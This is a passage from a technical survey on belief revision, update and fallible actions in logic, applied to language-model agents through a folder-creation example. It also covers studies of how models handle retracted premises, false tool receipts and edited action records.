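When there are several observations, the agent translates each one back to the initial state and revises by all of them together. If they conflict, it discards the less reliable ones, such as the older ones. Hunter and Delgrande also show that belief evolution is equivalent to carrying the whole plausibility ranking through the action, so that each resulting state keeps the rank of the state it came from. Shapiro and colleagues' rule that actions leave plausibility unchanged does the same, and the two approaches agree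 about an action followed by sensing. Extensions of action languages such as Son and Baral's don't carry the ranking through actions unless a designer adds this.

Belief evolution assumes that the agent knows which actions it performed and all their possible effects. A create command without permission doesn't break this assumption, because the rules cover that case. But suppose the disk is full, which the rules don't cover, and the agent observes that it has permission and that there is no folder. According to the rules, this can't happen after a create command. Hunter and Delgrande's agent would discard the correct observation and continue to believe that the folder exists, so an agent that can be wrong about its own actions needs a different theory.

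### Which actions count as updates

Lang disputes the usual view that revision is for static worlds and update is for changing ones. Revision can handle change if beliefs are dated, since "the folder existed on Monday" doesn't become false on Tuesday. And update fails for many changes that an agent observes. Suppose an agent knows that exactly one of Alice and Bob is in the office, then sees Bob walk out. Alice wasn't there, so the office is now empty. But an agent that updates by "Bob is not in the office" has to update each possible state separately. The state with only Alice in it stays the same, so the agent thinks she might still be there.

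The input to an update is therefore the effect of an action, not something that the agent observes. Lang describes this as "what you foresee is what you get", because once the agent has decided to act, it learns nothing new by waiting for the action to finish. Lang proves that an action corresponds to a Katsuno–Mendelzon update if and only if the agent can perform it in every state and each possible outcome is a state that the action would leave unchanged, so that repeating the action makes no difference. Flipping Son and Baral's lock between locked and unlocked fails this condition, as do tossing a coin and giving a 5% pay rise, although the pay rise is one of Katsuno and Mendelzon's own examples.

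Creating a folder passes, but the agent should update by "if permission is granted, the folder exists", not by "the folder exists". Update requires the new sentence to be true afterwards, so an agent that updates by "the folder exists" adds the folder to every state it considers possible, including those in which it has no permission. Gemini CLI's behaviour, as Gupta diagnoses it, fits this mistake.

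Logicians have responded to impossible changes by limiting which states an action can lead to. Aravanis and Koutras describe two versions by Fermé and colleagues. In one, the agent drops any state from which the change is impossible. In the folder example, this removes the case in which the command fails, so the agent still believes that the folder exists. In the other, such states stay as they were, which gives the right three possibilities. Aravanis and Koutras themselves allow for partial success. If a robot is told to move a cup to the table and fill it, and the cup may be broken, the agent should expect the cup to be on the table in either case, but full only if it is intact.

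The lack of feedback is a more basic limitation. Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern warned in *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994) that update rests on strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. In *Generalized Update* (1995), Boutilier combined revision and update, with each as a special case, so that an observed change can also correct the agent's earlier beliefs. Lang agrees that update can only predict what an action does, and that some form of revision has to deal with what the agent observes afterwards. Belief evolution and Shapiro and colleagues' theory both work this way. Logicians have therefore mostly accepted the objection and given update a smaller role.

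### How well language models revise

In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested what language models do when someone withdraws a reason for a conclusion. In AGM terms this is contraction, in which the agent stops believing the withdrawn sentence but doesn't start believing its negation.

In their simplest task, a model sees three candidates with scores, one of whom has priority. It must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. After the model answers, the researchers send a message that withdraws the priority, and they repeat the question. The answer should stay the same in half the cases, because the original candidate also has the highest score, and change in the other half. The researchers adapted three existing benchmarks in the same way: bAbI, in which the model tracks where people are, and FOLIO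 and ProofWriter, which test logical inference. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

| Task | Before the withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with brief reasoning | Should change, with brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
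| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

On every task except bAbI, the models did worse when the answer should have stayed the same. When they gave up one reason for a conclusion, they often gave up the conclusion too, even though another reason remained. In some of the written reasoning, a model stopped considering the candidate who had lost priority and compared only the other two.

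Accuracy varied widely between models. In the candidate task, when the answer should have stayed the same, Qwen3-14B was right 17.1% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 91.1%. Telling five of the models to judge by the remaining evidence raised their accuracy on such cases by only 3.2 percentage points on average across the four tasks. Fine-tuning on the candidate task raised it by 44.5 points on that task but by only 2 to 6 points on the others, so the models may mostly have learned that one task. All ten models are small and well behind current ones, and even brief reasoning helped a lot, so the problem is probably smaller for an agent that reasons at length before it acts.

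Earlier tests could not have revealed this pattern. Belief-R, which Wilie and colleagues published in 2024, tested whether models could tell if a conclusion still held after premises were added, but it never withdrew a premise. Two later benchmarks, ReviseQA and DeltaLogic, do remove premises, but according to Park and colleagues, they remove support only when the answer should change. A model that always abandoned its conclusion would therefore get those items right.

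Agents that store their conclusions in long-term memory can correct a false fact but keep an outdated conclusion drawn from it. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair* (2026), this reduced the accuracy of later answers from 0.996 to 0.907. Only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on the false fact needed repair, so deleting all of them would have been excessive.

None of these tests separates revision from update. The bAbI task comes closest, because when a report that Mary moved to the garden is withdrawn, the model must correct its belief about the past and then work out where she is now. But the task never presents the same sentence once as a correction and once as news of a change. Work on agent memory often merges the two. A survey, *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), defines revision as correcting a memory that is inaccurate or outdated, and uses "update"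 for adding an independent observation. *MoM* (2026), a memory design, is an exception because it has separate operations for replacing a value and for marking it as wrong. If a client raises a budget from $30,000 to $50,000 and later says the higher figure was an error, the memory can restore the earlier one.

The example of the book and the magazine could be adapted into a simple test. A model is told that exactly one of two folders, Archive and Backup, exists. In one version, a directory listing then shows Archive. In the other, the agent successfully creates Archive. When asked whether Backup exists, the model should answer "no" in the first version and "unknown" in the second.

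## Does doing an action show that it worked?

An agent that follows the axiom for B drops every situation in which its action was impossible. This caused no problem in the folder example, because every command counted as possible and permission only affected what the create command did. But designers usually put conditions like permission in Poss, and an agent can then conclude that an action worked just because it did the action.

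Claßen and Delgrande (2021), in *An Account of Intensional and Extensional Actions, and its Application to Belief*, show this with a robot arm that has an electromagnet. The arm can pick up an object if the arm is down, the object is nearby and made of iron, and the current is on. The agent knows all of this except whether the current is on, and it cannot observe the electromagnet. It does the pickup action. The argument goes as follows:

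1. Before acting, the agent considers two situations possible, one with the current on and one with it off.
2. Poss(pickup, s) is true only in the situation with the current on.
3. Under the axiom for B, the agent keeps only the results of situations in which Poss was true, so it drops the situation with the current off.
4. The pickup action returns the same sensing result in both situations, so nothing the agent observed gave it a reason to drop either.
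5. In the situation that remains, the successor state axiom implies that the arm is holding the object.
6. The agent therefore believes that the current was on and that it has lifted the object.

The current happens to be on in this example, so the agent's belief is true but unjustified. *On the Role of Possibility in Action Execution and Knowledge* (Vaezian, 2019) gives an example in which the belief is false. A robot tries to pick up a block without knowing that someone has glued it to the floor. The paper compares four versions of the axiom that logicians published between 1993 and 2003. The two oldest leave the robot's beliefs undefined after an impossible action, and under the other two the robot believes that it is holding the block. In the 1998 version, the robot keeps only the situations that match the real one in whether the action was possible. Picking up the block was impossible,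 so the robot believes that it is holding a block that is glued to the floor.

The standard axiom is defensible if "doing" an action means succeeding at it. A robot that has picked up iron with an electromagnet can then infer that the current was on. Thielscher (2000), in *Representing the Knowledge of a Robot*, notes that a robot may learn something from the fact that it could execute an action. The axiom also causes no trouble for a planner that only does actions it knows to be possible.

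The defence fails if the agent knows only that it tried the action. The robot knows it sent a signal to its arm, and a language model agent knows it issued a command. Vaezian therefore reads do(a, s) as the situation after the agent attempts a in s. Step 3 is then a mistake, because an agent can attempt an impossible action.

### Why deleting Poss is not enough

If we delete Poss(a, s∗) from the axiom for B, the agent keeps both the situation with the current on and the one with it off, but it has lifted the object in both. This is because Reiter's usual successor state axioms don't mention Poss, so they imply that the arm is holding the object after any pickup action, whether or not the current was on.

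Reiter called the result of an impossible action a ghost situation and excluded such situations from consideration. A planner can ignore them, but an agent checking whether its action failed has to consider what the world would be like if it had.

Claßen and Delgrande's repair is to put each action's precondition into its effect axioms. "Picking up an object makes the arm hold it" becomes "picking up an object makes the arm hold it if the pickup was possible". For any fluent F, Vaezian derives this successor state axiom:

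F(do(a, s)) ≡ (γ⁺(a, s) ∧ Poss(a, s)) ∨ (F(s) ∧ (¬γ⁻(a, s) ∨ ¬Poss(a, s)))

Here a makes F true under condition γ⁺ and false under condition γ⁻. If Poss(a, s) is false, the axiom reduces to F(do(a, s)) ≡ F(s), so a failed action changes nothing. If every action is always possible, it reduces to Reiter's axiom. Because this axiom handles failure, the axiom for B can safely omit Poss.

According to Vaezian, Reiter came close to this in 1991. His effect axioms at the time included Poss, but he inferred what stays the same only for possible actions, so the result of a failed action was undefined. He left Poss out of the effect axioms in his 2001 book.

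To compare the three versions, suppose again that the agent knows there is no Archive folder but doesn't know whether it has permission to create one. In s₁ it has permission, and in s₂, the actual situation, it doesn't. The agent then issues the create command, which prints nothing.

| Version | Result in s₁ | Result in s₂ (actual) | What the agent believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poss in the axiom for B | Folder exists | Dropped | It has permission and the folder exists |
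| Poss deleted | Folder exists | Folder exists | The folder exists; permission unknown |
| Permission in the effect axiom | Folder exists | No folder | The folder exists if and only if it has permission |

In the first two versions, the agent sees no reason to check. If it lists the folders anyway and Archive is missing, the listing contradicts every situation it considers possible, and its beliefs become inconsistent. The third version is the axiom for E from the earlier examples. With it, the agent can learn from one look at the disk both whether the folder exists and whether it had permission.

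How much the agent learns from that look depends on whether it knows why the command can fail. Thielscher uses separate sets of axioms for an action's actual effects and for what the robot knows about them. His robot Dumbie knows that a button has something to do with a door, but not that pressing it always opens a closed door and closes an open one. After each press, Dumbie doesn't know whether the door changed. An agent that understood the create command this poorly would consider all four combinations of P and E possible after issuing it. If a listing then didn't show Archive, the agent would learn that there is no folder, but nothing about permission.

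### Two moves later

Suppose the agent doesn't look, and moves first the report and then the notes.

| After | With permission | Without permission | Is anything called Archive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating the folder | An empty folder | Nothing | Only with permission |
| Moving the report | A folder containing the report | The report, renamed "Archive" | Yes, in both cases |
| Moving the notes | A folder containing both files | The notes, renamed "Archive"; the report is lost | Yes, in both cases |

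Right after the create command, the agent could have found out whether it worked by checking for anything called Archive. After one move, this check no longer helps. Let N(s) mean that something on the disk is called Archive. Leaving the delete command aside, its successor state axiom is:

N(do(a, s)) ≡ (a = create ∧ P(s)) ∨ a = move ∨ N(s)

When *a* is "move", the right-hand side is true in every situation. A check whose result depends only on *N* will therefore succeed after any move, so the agent can't use it to rule anything out. An agent that took the result as proof that a folder exists would then overwrite its files.

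A check that distinguishes folders from files still works, but after the second move it comes too late to save the report.

The moves also show a limit of the repair. Suppose a designer makes E a precondition for moving a file. Under the original axiom for B, moving a file would then convince the agent that the folder exists. Under the repaired axioms, a move without a folder would change nothing, so the agent would believe that the report was safe whether or not the folder existed. In fact, the command renames the file when there is no folder, so the designer has to add the renaming as a separate effect.

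Vaezian acknowledges exceptions to the rule that failed actions change nothing, such as a counter that goes up with every attempted action, but considers them very special cases. Such exceptions are probably more common on a computer, where a failed command can leave behind a half-written file or a lock. The rule works better for robots like the one in Vaezian's other example, which tries to pick up a glued object and then goes to the next room. Under the old axioms, the object ends up in the next room too, while under the new ones it stays where it was.

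### Receipts as sensing results

In these theories, a receipt is the sensing result of a physical action, as when the create command printed its own errors. It can tell the agent something only if the agent considers two situations possible in which the action would return different receipts:

∃s′ ∃s″ [B(s′, s) ∧ B(s″, s) ∧ SF(a, s′) ∧ ¬SF(a, s″)]

Even then, the receipt may not show whether the action had its intended effect. Suppose the agent doesn't initially know whether it has permission or whether the folder exists. The table compares three create commands that each print either "success" or "error".

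| The command prints "success" if | SF(create, s) | After "success" | After "error" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has run | TRUE | The folder may or may not exist | Never happens |
| There is a folder afterwards | P(s) ∨ E(s) | The folder exists; permission unknown | No folder, no permission |
| It has made a new folder | P(s) ∧ ¬E(s) | The folder exists and the agent has permission | The folder may or may not exist |

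"Success" is more informative from the third command than from the second, but "error" is less informative. The third command prints "error" if the agent lacks permission, but also if the folder already existed. An agent that takes every error to mean "there is no folder" would be wrong in the latter case. If the agent already knows that there is no folder, the second and third commands are equally informative, so how informative a receipt is depends on what the agent knew before.

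Scherl and Levesque assumed that sensing actions change only knowledge, and that a designer can split any mixed action into a physical part and a sensing part. Vaezian finds this split unnatural for an action like tasting honey to see how sweet it is, which also uses up some of the honey. Vaezian would let a sensing action change any fluent except the one it senses. The create command breaks even this rule, since its receipt is about the folder it creates. That isn't a problem here, because SF describes the situation before the action, and the successor state axiom then determines what follows.

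Sensing can fail too, and logicians disagree about what the agent learns when it does. Lobo, Mendez and Taylor, in *Knowledge and the Action Description Language A*, describe a robot that wakes up in a room and looks for an open door. If it isn't facing the door, it learns that it isn't. In Vaezian's account, a robot that tries to see an object's colour in the dark learns nothing, not even that it is dark.

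The right treatment depends on whether a failed reading looks different from a successful one. Suppose a listing is empty both when there are no folders and when the agent isn't allowed to read the disk. If R(s) means that the agent is allowed to read the disk, then SF(list, s) ≡ R(s) ∧ E(s). After a listing without Archive, the agent should consider both a missing folder and a lack of permission as possible explanations.

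### Actions with several outcomes

So far, each command has had only one possible outcome in a given situation, so the agent was uncertain about the result only because it didn't know which situation it was in. But a tossed coin can land either way, and a command may occasionally fail for no identifiable reason.

Claßen and Delgrande represent such actions with two kinds of argument. In flip(x, y), the agent chooses the coin x, and "nature", meaning everything outside the agent's control, determines the outcome y. The agent knows that it flipped the coin, but not whether it did flip(coin, heads) or flip(coin, tails). Both are ordinary actions with fixed effects, so Reiter's solution to the frame problem still works. Nature's arguments can't appear in preconditions, since whether an action is possible doesn't depend on how it turns out.

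Each outcome also has a plausibility rank, with 0 for the most plausible as before. Heads and tails have rank 0, a failed flip that leaves the coin in the agent's hand has rank 1, and the coin landing on its side has rank 2. The agent ranks each resulting situation by adding the outcome's rank to the rank of the earlier situation. After flipping the coin, the agent believes that it shows heads or tails but has no belief about which.

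In the folder example, suppose the agent finds it plausible that it has permission (rank 0) and less plausible that it doesn't (rank 1). With permission, the command normally works (rank 0) but may fail for an unknown reason (rank 1).

| Permission | Outcome | Rank | Folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The command works | 0 + 0 = 0 | Yes |
| Yes | The command fails for an unknown reason | 0 + 1 = 1 | No |
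| No | Nothing happens | 1 + 0 = 1 | No |

The agent believes that the folder exists. If a listing then shows no Archive folder, the agent drops the first row and has no view on which of the other two is right. Hunter and Delgrande's belief evolution went wrong when the disk was full, because no rule covered that case. Here, "fails for an unknown reason" covers it, so the designer doesn't have to think of every cause, but does have to think of adding that outcome and decide how plausible it is.

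Sensors can have several outcomes too. In one of Claßen and Delgrande's examples, a light sensor normally works but sometimes wrongly reports "on" or "off", and each error adds 1 to the rank. The agent starts with no idea whether the light is on.

| Reports so far | Lowest rank with the light on | Lowest rank with the light off | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1 | 0 | Off |
| Off, on | 1 | 1 | None |
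| Off, on, on | 1 | 2 | On |

After the third report, the agent also believes that the first one was wrong. A designer could treat unreliable receipts the same way if the errors are isolated. Claßen and Delgrande leave lasting malfunctions to future work. A tool that always prints "success" has a lasting malfunction, and an agent that treated each false message as a separate error would grow more confident in its mistake each time it asked.

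Other logicians have used extra arguments for similar purposes. In Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque's *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (1999), a robot tries to advance a distance x, and the extra argument y is the distance it actually advances, which is close to x. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) explains a version of the situation calculus, proposed by Giuseppe De Giacomo and Yves Lespérance in 2021, in which every action has an argument for the environment's reaction. The extra argument can even represent the agent performing a different action from the one it intended, such as pressing the wrong switch.

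Lobo and colleagues take a different approach in their action language A_k, which describes actions in three kinds of sentence:

- "a causes f if p" means that action a makes f true when p holds.
- "a causes to know f if p" means that a reveals whether f is true when p holds.
- "a may affect f if p" means that a may change whether f is true when p holds.

An action of the second kind adds knowledge, and one of the third kind can remove it. For example, an agent that can see a coin on the table knows which side is up. If it tosses the coin, it no longer knows until it looks again. For a create command that sometimes fails, a designer could write "create may affect folderExists if permission, ¬folderExists". Without the condition ¬folderExists, the command could also make an existing folder disappear.

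In Lobo and colleagues' main example, a robot has to break up a bag of ice by dropping it. After each drop, the robot no longer knows whether the ice is solid, so it picks up the bag and checks, repeating this until the ice breaks. The rules guarantee that the ice breaks by the third drop. If each drop only might break the ice, nobody could prove that the robot would ever finish. Nor can anyone prove that an agent will finish if it keeps issuing a create command until a folder appears, and it will never finish if it lacks permission to create the folder.

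### Event models

Dynamic epistemic logic, which studies how events change what agents know, represents an action by its possible outcomes. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) describes this logic as nearly the standard way to plan for several agents with different knowledge. *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains* (Bolander, Gierasimczuk and Occhipinti Liberman, 2021) sets out a single-agent version.

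The agent's knowledge consists of a set of possible worlds W, a relation R that links worlds the agent can't tell apart, and a list of the facts that are true in each world. An action is an event model, which has a similar structure. It has a set of events and a relation Q that links events the agent can't tell apart. Each event e also has a precondition pre(e), which determines when e can happen, and a postcondition post(e), which specifies the facts e makes true or false. *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change* (van Ditmarsch and Kooi, 2008) proves that for any event with more complicated postconditions, some event with simple ones has an equivalent result.

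The product update computes what the agent knows after the action:

- The new worlds are the pairs (w, e) in which pre(e) is true in w.
- The agent can't tell (w, e) from (v, f) if and only if w R v and e Q f.
- The facts in (w, e) are those in w, changed as post(e) specifies.

The create command has two events. "Success" requires permission and makes E true, while "failure" requires a lack of permission and changes nothing. If the agent again knows that there is no folder but not whether it has permission, the product update gives:

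| World before | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| w₁: permission, no folder | Permission, folder | Can't happen |
| w₂: no permission, no folder | Can't happen | No permission, no folder |

If the command prints nothing, Q links success and failure, so the agent can't tell the two remaining worlds apart. It knows only that the folder exists if and only if the agent has permission, as under Claßen and Delgrande's repair. If the command returns a reliable receipt, Q doesn't link success and failure, and the agent knows afterwards which world it is in. The receipt changes only this link, not the preconditions or postconditions.

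Bolander and colleagues also have their own form of the repair, which replaces any action that is sometimes impossible with a "try" version. The "try" version is always possible, but it leaves the world unchanged when the original action is impossible. For example, an agent can always try to open a locked door, but the door stays shut.

For one agent, a set of possible states would be enough. Bolander and colleagues use event models partly because they describe actions compactly and partly because they extend to several agents, who may see the same event differently. But like the axiom for B, the product update can't restore a possibility that the agent has wrongly excluded. If success is the only event in the agent's model of the create command, the agent can't explain a missing folder. Thielscher and Son write that there is still no established theory of how to revise these models when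 actions and sensors are uncertain and beliefs turn out to be false. They propose versions of the AGM postulates as a test for future theories.

### How belief states grow

If every action has one outcome per situation, the number of situations an agent considers possible never grows, as Vaezian points out. Each situation leads to exactly one next situation, and sensing can only rule some out. If actions can have several outcomes, the number can grow quickly. Suppose an agent knows that it has permission and issues create commands for different folders, and each command may silently fail for its own unknown reason. There are two possibilities after one command, four after two, and 2ᵏ after k, so twenty commands give more than a million.

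The number doubles only if the failures are independent. If the only possible problem is a full disk, which would make all ten commands fail, the agent has two possibilities to consider, however many folders it tries to create.

An agent can also merge possibilities in which the present facts are the same. Bolander and colleagues do this after every product update, keeping one world for each combination of facts among the worlds that the agent can't tell apart. Three attempts to create the same folder can succeed or fail in eight ways, but only two worlds remain, one with the folder and one without. In the situation calculus, situations stay separate because they are histories. After the three light reports, Claßen and Delgrande's agent has six histories to consider, though the light can only be on or off. Merging them would save memory, but the agent could no longer work out which report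 was wrong.

Merging doesn't help with ten different folders, since every combination of existing and missing folders is a different state. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) gives a similar example of a father collecting parcels from a post office. With n parcels there are at least 2ⁿ states, because each parcel can be at the post office or at home, but the length of the shortest plan grows only in proportion to n. The rules for going somewhere and picking something up are the same for any number of parcels. Planning programs therefore store the rules and try to explore only the states that matter.

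Observing more often also keeps the number of possible states small. An agent that checks the disk after each of the ten create commands never has to consider more than two. If it checks only once at the end, a single listing still shows which folders exist, but the agent has to act with up to 1,024 possible states before then.

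## Correcting a false record of one's own actions

The coding agent in Zhong and colleagues' report ran its delete command in the wrong folder. The command worked, but the agent was wrong about which action it had performed. The axiom for B can't describe this mistake, because under that axiom an agent always knows what it has done.

Delgrande and Levesque (2012), in *Belief Revision with Sensing and Fallible Actions*, drop that assumption. They add a predicate Alt(a₁, a₂, s), which means that an agent that thinks it is doing a₁ in s may really be doing a₂. A designer decides which actions an agent can confuse, and when. For example, an agent that pushes a button in the dark might hit the one next to it, but with the light on it always hits the right one. Alt also covers failure, because one of the alternatives can be "null", an action with no effects. For a create command that sometimes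 does nothing, the designer can write:

Alt(create, a, s) ≡ a = create ∨ a = null

### What the agent did and what it thinks it did

Delgrande and Levesque give an example with three switches, left, centre and right, which are all off. If the agent deliberately flips the left switch, it believes the left switch is on. If it reaches for the centre switch in bad light and flips the left one by accident, it believes the left switch is still off. The physical action is the same in both cases, so in the situation calculus both lead to the same situation, do(flip(left), S₀). The relation B(s′, s) depends only on situations, so it can't give the agent different beliefs in each case.

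Delgrande and Levesque therefore use a relation with four arguments, B(s′, n, σ, s). The actual situation s includes everything the agent did, and σ is the sequence of actions the agent thinks it performed. The agent gives s′ the plausibility rank n, where 0 is again the most plausible. For a language model agent, σ corresponds roughly to the record and s to the world.

While the agent acts without sensing, σ and s can drift further apart. Sensing corrects this because its result depends on the actual situation. If the agent that reached for the centre switch now checks the left one, it finds that switch on and concludes that it must have flipped it. This one observation corrects the agent's beliefs about both the present and its own past actions.

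The ranks change as follows:

- After a physical action, the results of the intended action keep their ranks. The results of each possible mistake get a higher number than any rank in use so far.
- After sensing, the situations that fit the result all move down by the same amount, so that the best of them has rank 0. The situations that don't fit get higher numbers than all of those that do.

The agent never discards a situation, so later information can restore one it had ruled out. Delgrande and Levesque work through a case in which an agent tries to paint an object red and fails. The folder example gives the same numbers if the agent doesn't know whether Archive already exists, Archive in fact doesn't exist, and the create command does nothing.

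| Possible history | Rank after the command | Folder in the listing? | Rank after a listing without Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No folder; the command worked | 0 | Yes | 2 |
| Folder already there; the command ran | 0 | Yes | 2 |
| No folder; the command did nothing | 1 | No | 0 |
| Folder already there; the command did nothing | 1 | Yes | 3 |

Before the listing, the agent believes that the folder exists. Afterwards it believes that there is no folder and that its command did nothing.

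The theory explains how to correct a mistake but gives the agent no reason to look for one. Delgrande and Levesque prove that an agent that believes φ expects to still believe φ after checking, so in the example, the agent expects the listing to show Archive.

### Being told and seeing for oneself

Delgrande and Levesque distinguish sensing φ from being told φ. What an agent senses depends on the actual situation, but it accepts what it is told whether or not it is true. A directory listing is normally sensing, while a "success" message that a tool prints regardless of the outcome is closer to being told.

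By default, an agent believes the latest information it received, so if it sees that a folder does not exist and then reads a message that it does, it will believe the message. This is a poor rule for an agent with unreliable tools. Delgrande and Levesque suggest giving each situation two numbers, one that changes with sensing and one that changes with being told, and comparing the sensing numbers first. What the agent is told would then settle only the questions that sensing leaves open.

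The 2012 rules also have the odd effect of making the agent blame older actions first. Suppose a light is on, and the agent toggles its switch twice and then finds the light off. One of the toggles probably failed, but nothing indicates which. Each new failure gets a higher rank than all earlier ones, so a failure of only the first toggle has rank 1 and a failure of only the second has rank 2. The agent therefore blames the first toggle. An agent that had issued twenty commands would tend to blame the oldest one that could explain the problem.

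In a later paper, *A Formal Account of Nondeterministic and Failed Actions* (2013), Delgrande and Levesque let the designer give each alternative its own plausibility. If every failed toggle adds 1, the two explanations are equally plausible, so the agent believes only that one of the toggles failed. They also suggest separating the mistakes an agent can make from those it thinks it can make. Their example is a dart player who believes he always hits the board but in fact often misses.

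### Doubting the action or the observation

Delgrande and Levesque's agent always believes its latest observation and adjusts its history to fit, even when the observation is wrong. In *Belief Change in the Context of Fallible Actions and Observations* (2006), Hunter and Delgrande proposed ranking actions on the same scale as states and observations, so that an agent can compare them. Their *Belief Change with Uncertain Action Histories* (2015) gives the full version, which drops belief evolution's assumption that the agent knows which actions it took.

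The agent starts with a ranking of initial states. For each later step, it has a ranking of the actions that may have happened and a ranking of the states that its observation supports. In the simplest version, the rank of a whole history is the sum:

rank(history) = initial state + all actions + all observations

The agent believes the history with the lowest total, provided that each state in it is what the previous state and action would produce.

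Suppose an agent believes that a lamp is on, toggles the switch, and sees that the lamp is still on. It may have been wrong about the lamp at the start, the toggle may have failed, or it may have misread the lamp. The agent accepts the least implausible explanation, which is the one with the lowest rank. In the folder example, suppose that a create command that does nothing has rank 2 and a listing that misses an existing folder has rank 20. If the listing doesn't show Archive, the agent concludes that its command failed. If the listing came from an outdated cache and a wrong listing had rank 1, the agent would continue to believe that the folder exists.

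Evidence can also add up. In one example, Bob believes with strength 3 that he turned off his office lamp. Alice tells him that it is still on, but he gives her report strength 2, so he thinks she is mistaken. Then Eve tells him the same thing, and he gives her report strength 2 as well. Together, the two reports outweigh his memory, and he concludes that he didn't turn off the lamp. An agent could combine two error messages about one command in the same way, if they are independent.

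The method also lets an agent infer what others have done. Bob leaves a cookie on his desk, and Trent later reports that someone has bitten it. Bob assigns rank 1 to Alice biting it, 3 to Eve biting it, and 9 to Trent being wrong, so he concludes that Alice bit it. Similarly, an agent that finds no Archive folder could weigh whether its command failed or a backup program deleted the folder. Delgrande and Levesque leave actions by others to future work.

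The agent needs a number for every possible action and observation, and finding the best history can take a lot of computation. Hunter and Delgrande prove that it is NP-complete just to decide whether some history gives every action and observation its most plausible value. No known method solves such problems quickly in all cases.

### Execution monitoring

A robot may not need to know what went wrong as long as it can get back on track. De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski (1998), in *Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs*, describe a robot that checks the world against its internal model as it works and corrects any difference that matters. The robot runs a program written in Golog, a programming language based on the situation calculus. After each step, a monitor does the following:

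1. It checks whether anything has happened that the robot's model didn't predict.
2. If so, it simulates the rest of the program from the new situation. If the program can still reach its goal, the robot carries on.
3. Otherwise, it finds the shortest sequence of actions that would allow the program to reach its goal, and the robot does those actions first.

In their demonstration, a robot builds a tower of lettered blocks that spells "rome" while someone else keeps moving blocks around. This person first covers several blocks, but the robot has enough others and ignores the change. The person then covers every remaining "o", so the robot moves one block to the table to free an "o". Later the robot has to clear a pile of three blocks.

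In the folder example, a monitor would prevent the loss of the files. After the create command failed, it would detect that the folder was missing, simulate the moves, and determine that the files would not end up in Archive. It would then insert another create command before the moves.

However, De Giacomo and colleagues assume that every difference between the model and the world comes from outside, and that the robot observes each outside action. They recognise that the second assumption is doubtful, since people usually see that a sandwich is gone without seeing the dog eat it. They therefore have the robot invent an action for each fluent that has the wrong value. In the folder example, the robot would treat the missing folder as though someone had deleted it. It would know that the folder was missing but still believe that its own command had worked. If it lacked permission without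 knowing it, it could repeat the command forever, like the agent that updates and revises step by step. So an accurate account of the past can matter even when the agent only needs to recover.

### Editing the record of a language model agent

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested how language model agents behave when their record differs from the state of the world. They cite Delgrande and Levesque's theory as a precedent. Their practical concern is software that shortens or repairs an agent's record, or passes a task to another agent, and so needs a way to handle past mistakes.

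They stopped agents partway through a task and saved the record and the exact state of the environment. They then edited one or the other and had a model continue the task. In terms of the theory, they could change either σ or s while keeping the other fixed.

The first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up and entering the right value for each slot. Pakhomov and colleagues took 319 states in which an agent had entered a wrong value. They left the wrong value in the grid and gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 four versions of the record. For each run, they took the next three slots that needed a correct value and scored the share that had one when the model stopped. In 272 of the 319 states, these three slots included the one with the mistake.

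| Version of the record | Score |
|---|---|
| Unedited, with the mistake visible | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a truthful note that identifies the mistake and gives the correct value | 65.8% |
| Falsified, so that the agent appears to have entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The truthful note raised the score by 15.2 percentage points compared with the empty note (95% interval 12.5 to 18.0). Falsifying the record lowered it by 6.4 points compared with the unedited record (4.0 to 8.9). Both edits showed the model the correct value, so a model that only copied values from its record should have scored higher after both.

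One explanation is that the models used the record as a list of what remained to be done. If the record marks a slot as correctly filled, the model has no reason to return to it, just as Delgrande and Levesque's agent has no reason to doubt an action that it thinks it performed. But this explains only the 2.3 points of the 6.4-point loss that came from the falsified slot. The other 4.1 points came from the other slots, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for them. Of the 15.2 points gained from the truthful note, 11.6 came from the slot that the note named.

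Merely pointing out the mistake may not be enough. In a separate run, a note that identified the wrong value without giving the right one had no clear effect compared with an empty note (a gain of 1.6 points, 97.5% interval −1.0 to 4.4). A note with only the correct value raised the score by 11.7 points compared with the unedited record. The models may have believed the warning but failed to find the right value in the 24 steps they had.

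### True and false receipts

The second experiment used AppWorld, which simulates everyday applications such as email. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped an agent just after its first successful change to the application's database, in one task from each of 65 families. They independently varied whether the receipt reported success or failure and whether the change stayed in the database. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from that point, in a total of 1,040 runs. The table shows how often the models completed the whole task.

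| Receipt | Change absent | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% (false receipt) | 48.8% (true receipt) |
| Failure | 45.4% (true receipt) | 38.5% (false receipt) |

With a true receipt, the models did about equally well whether or not the change had been made. They scored 16.9 points lower with a false success receipt than with a true failure receipt, and 10.4 points lower with a false failure receipt than with a true success receipt. The effect of a success receipt, relative to a failure receipt, therefore differed by 27.3 points depending on whether the change had been made (97.5% interval 14.2 to 41.5).

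Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the experiment with six more models. The dependence was positive for six of the eight models at the 97.5% level and for seven at the 95% level. The exception, GPT-4o-mini, showed no clear effect. It repeated the original request in more than half of its runs whichever receipt it had and whether or not the change was there.

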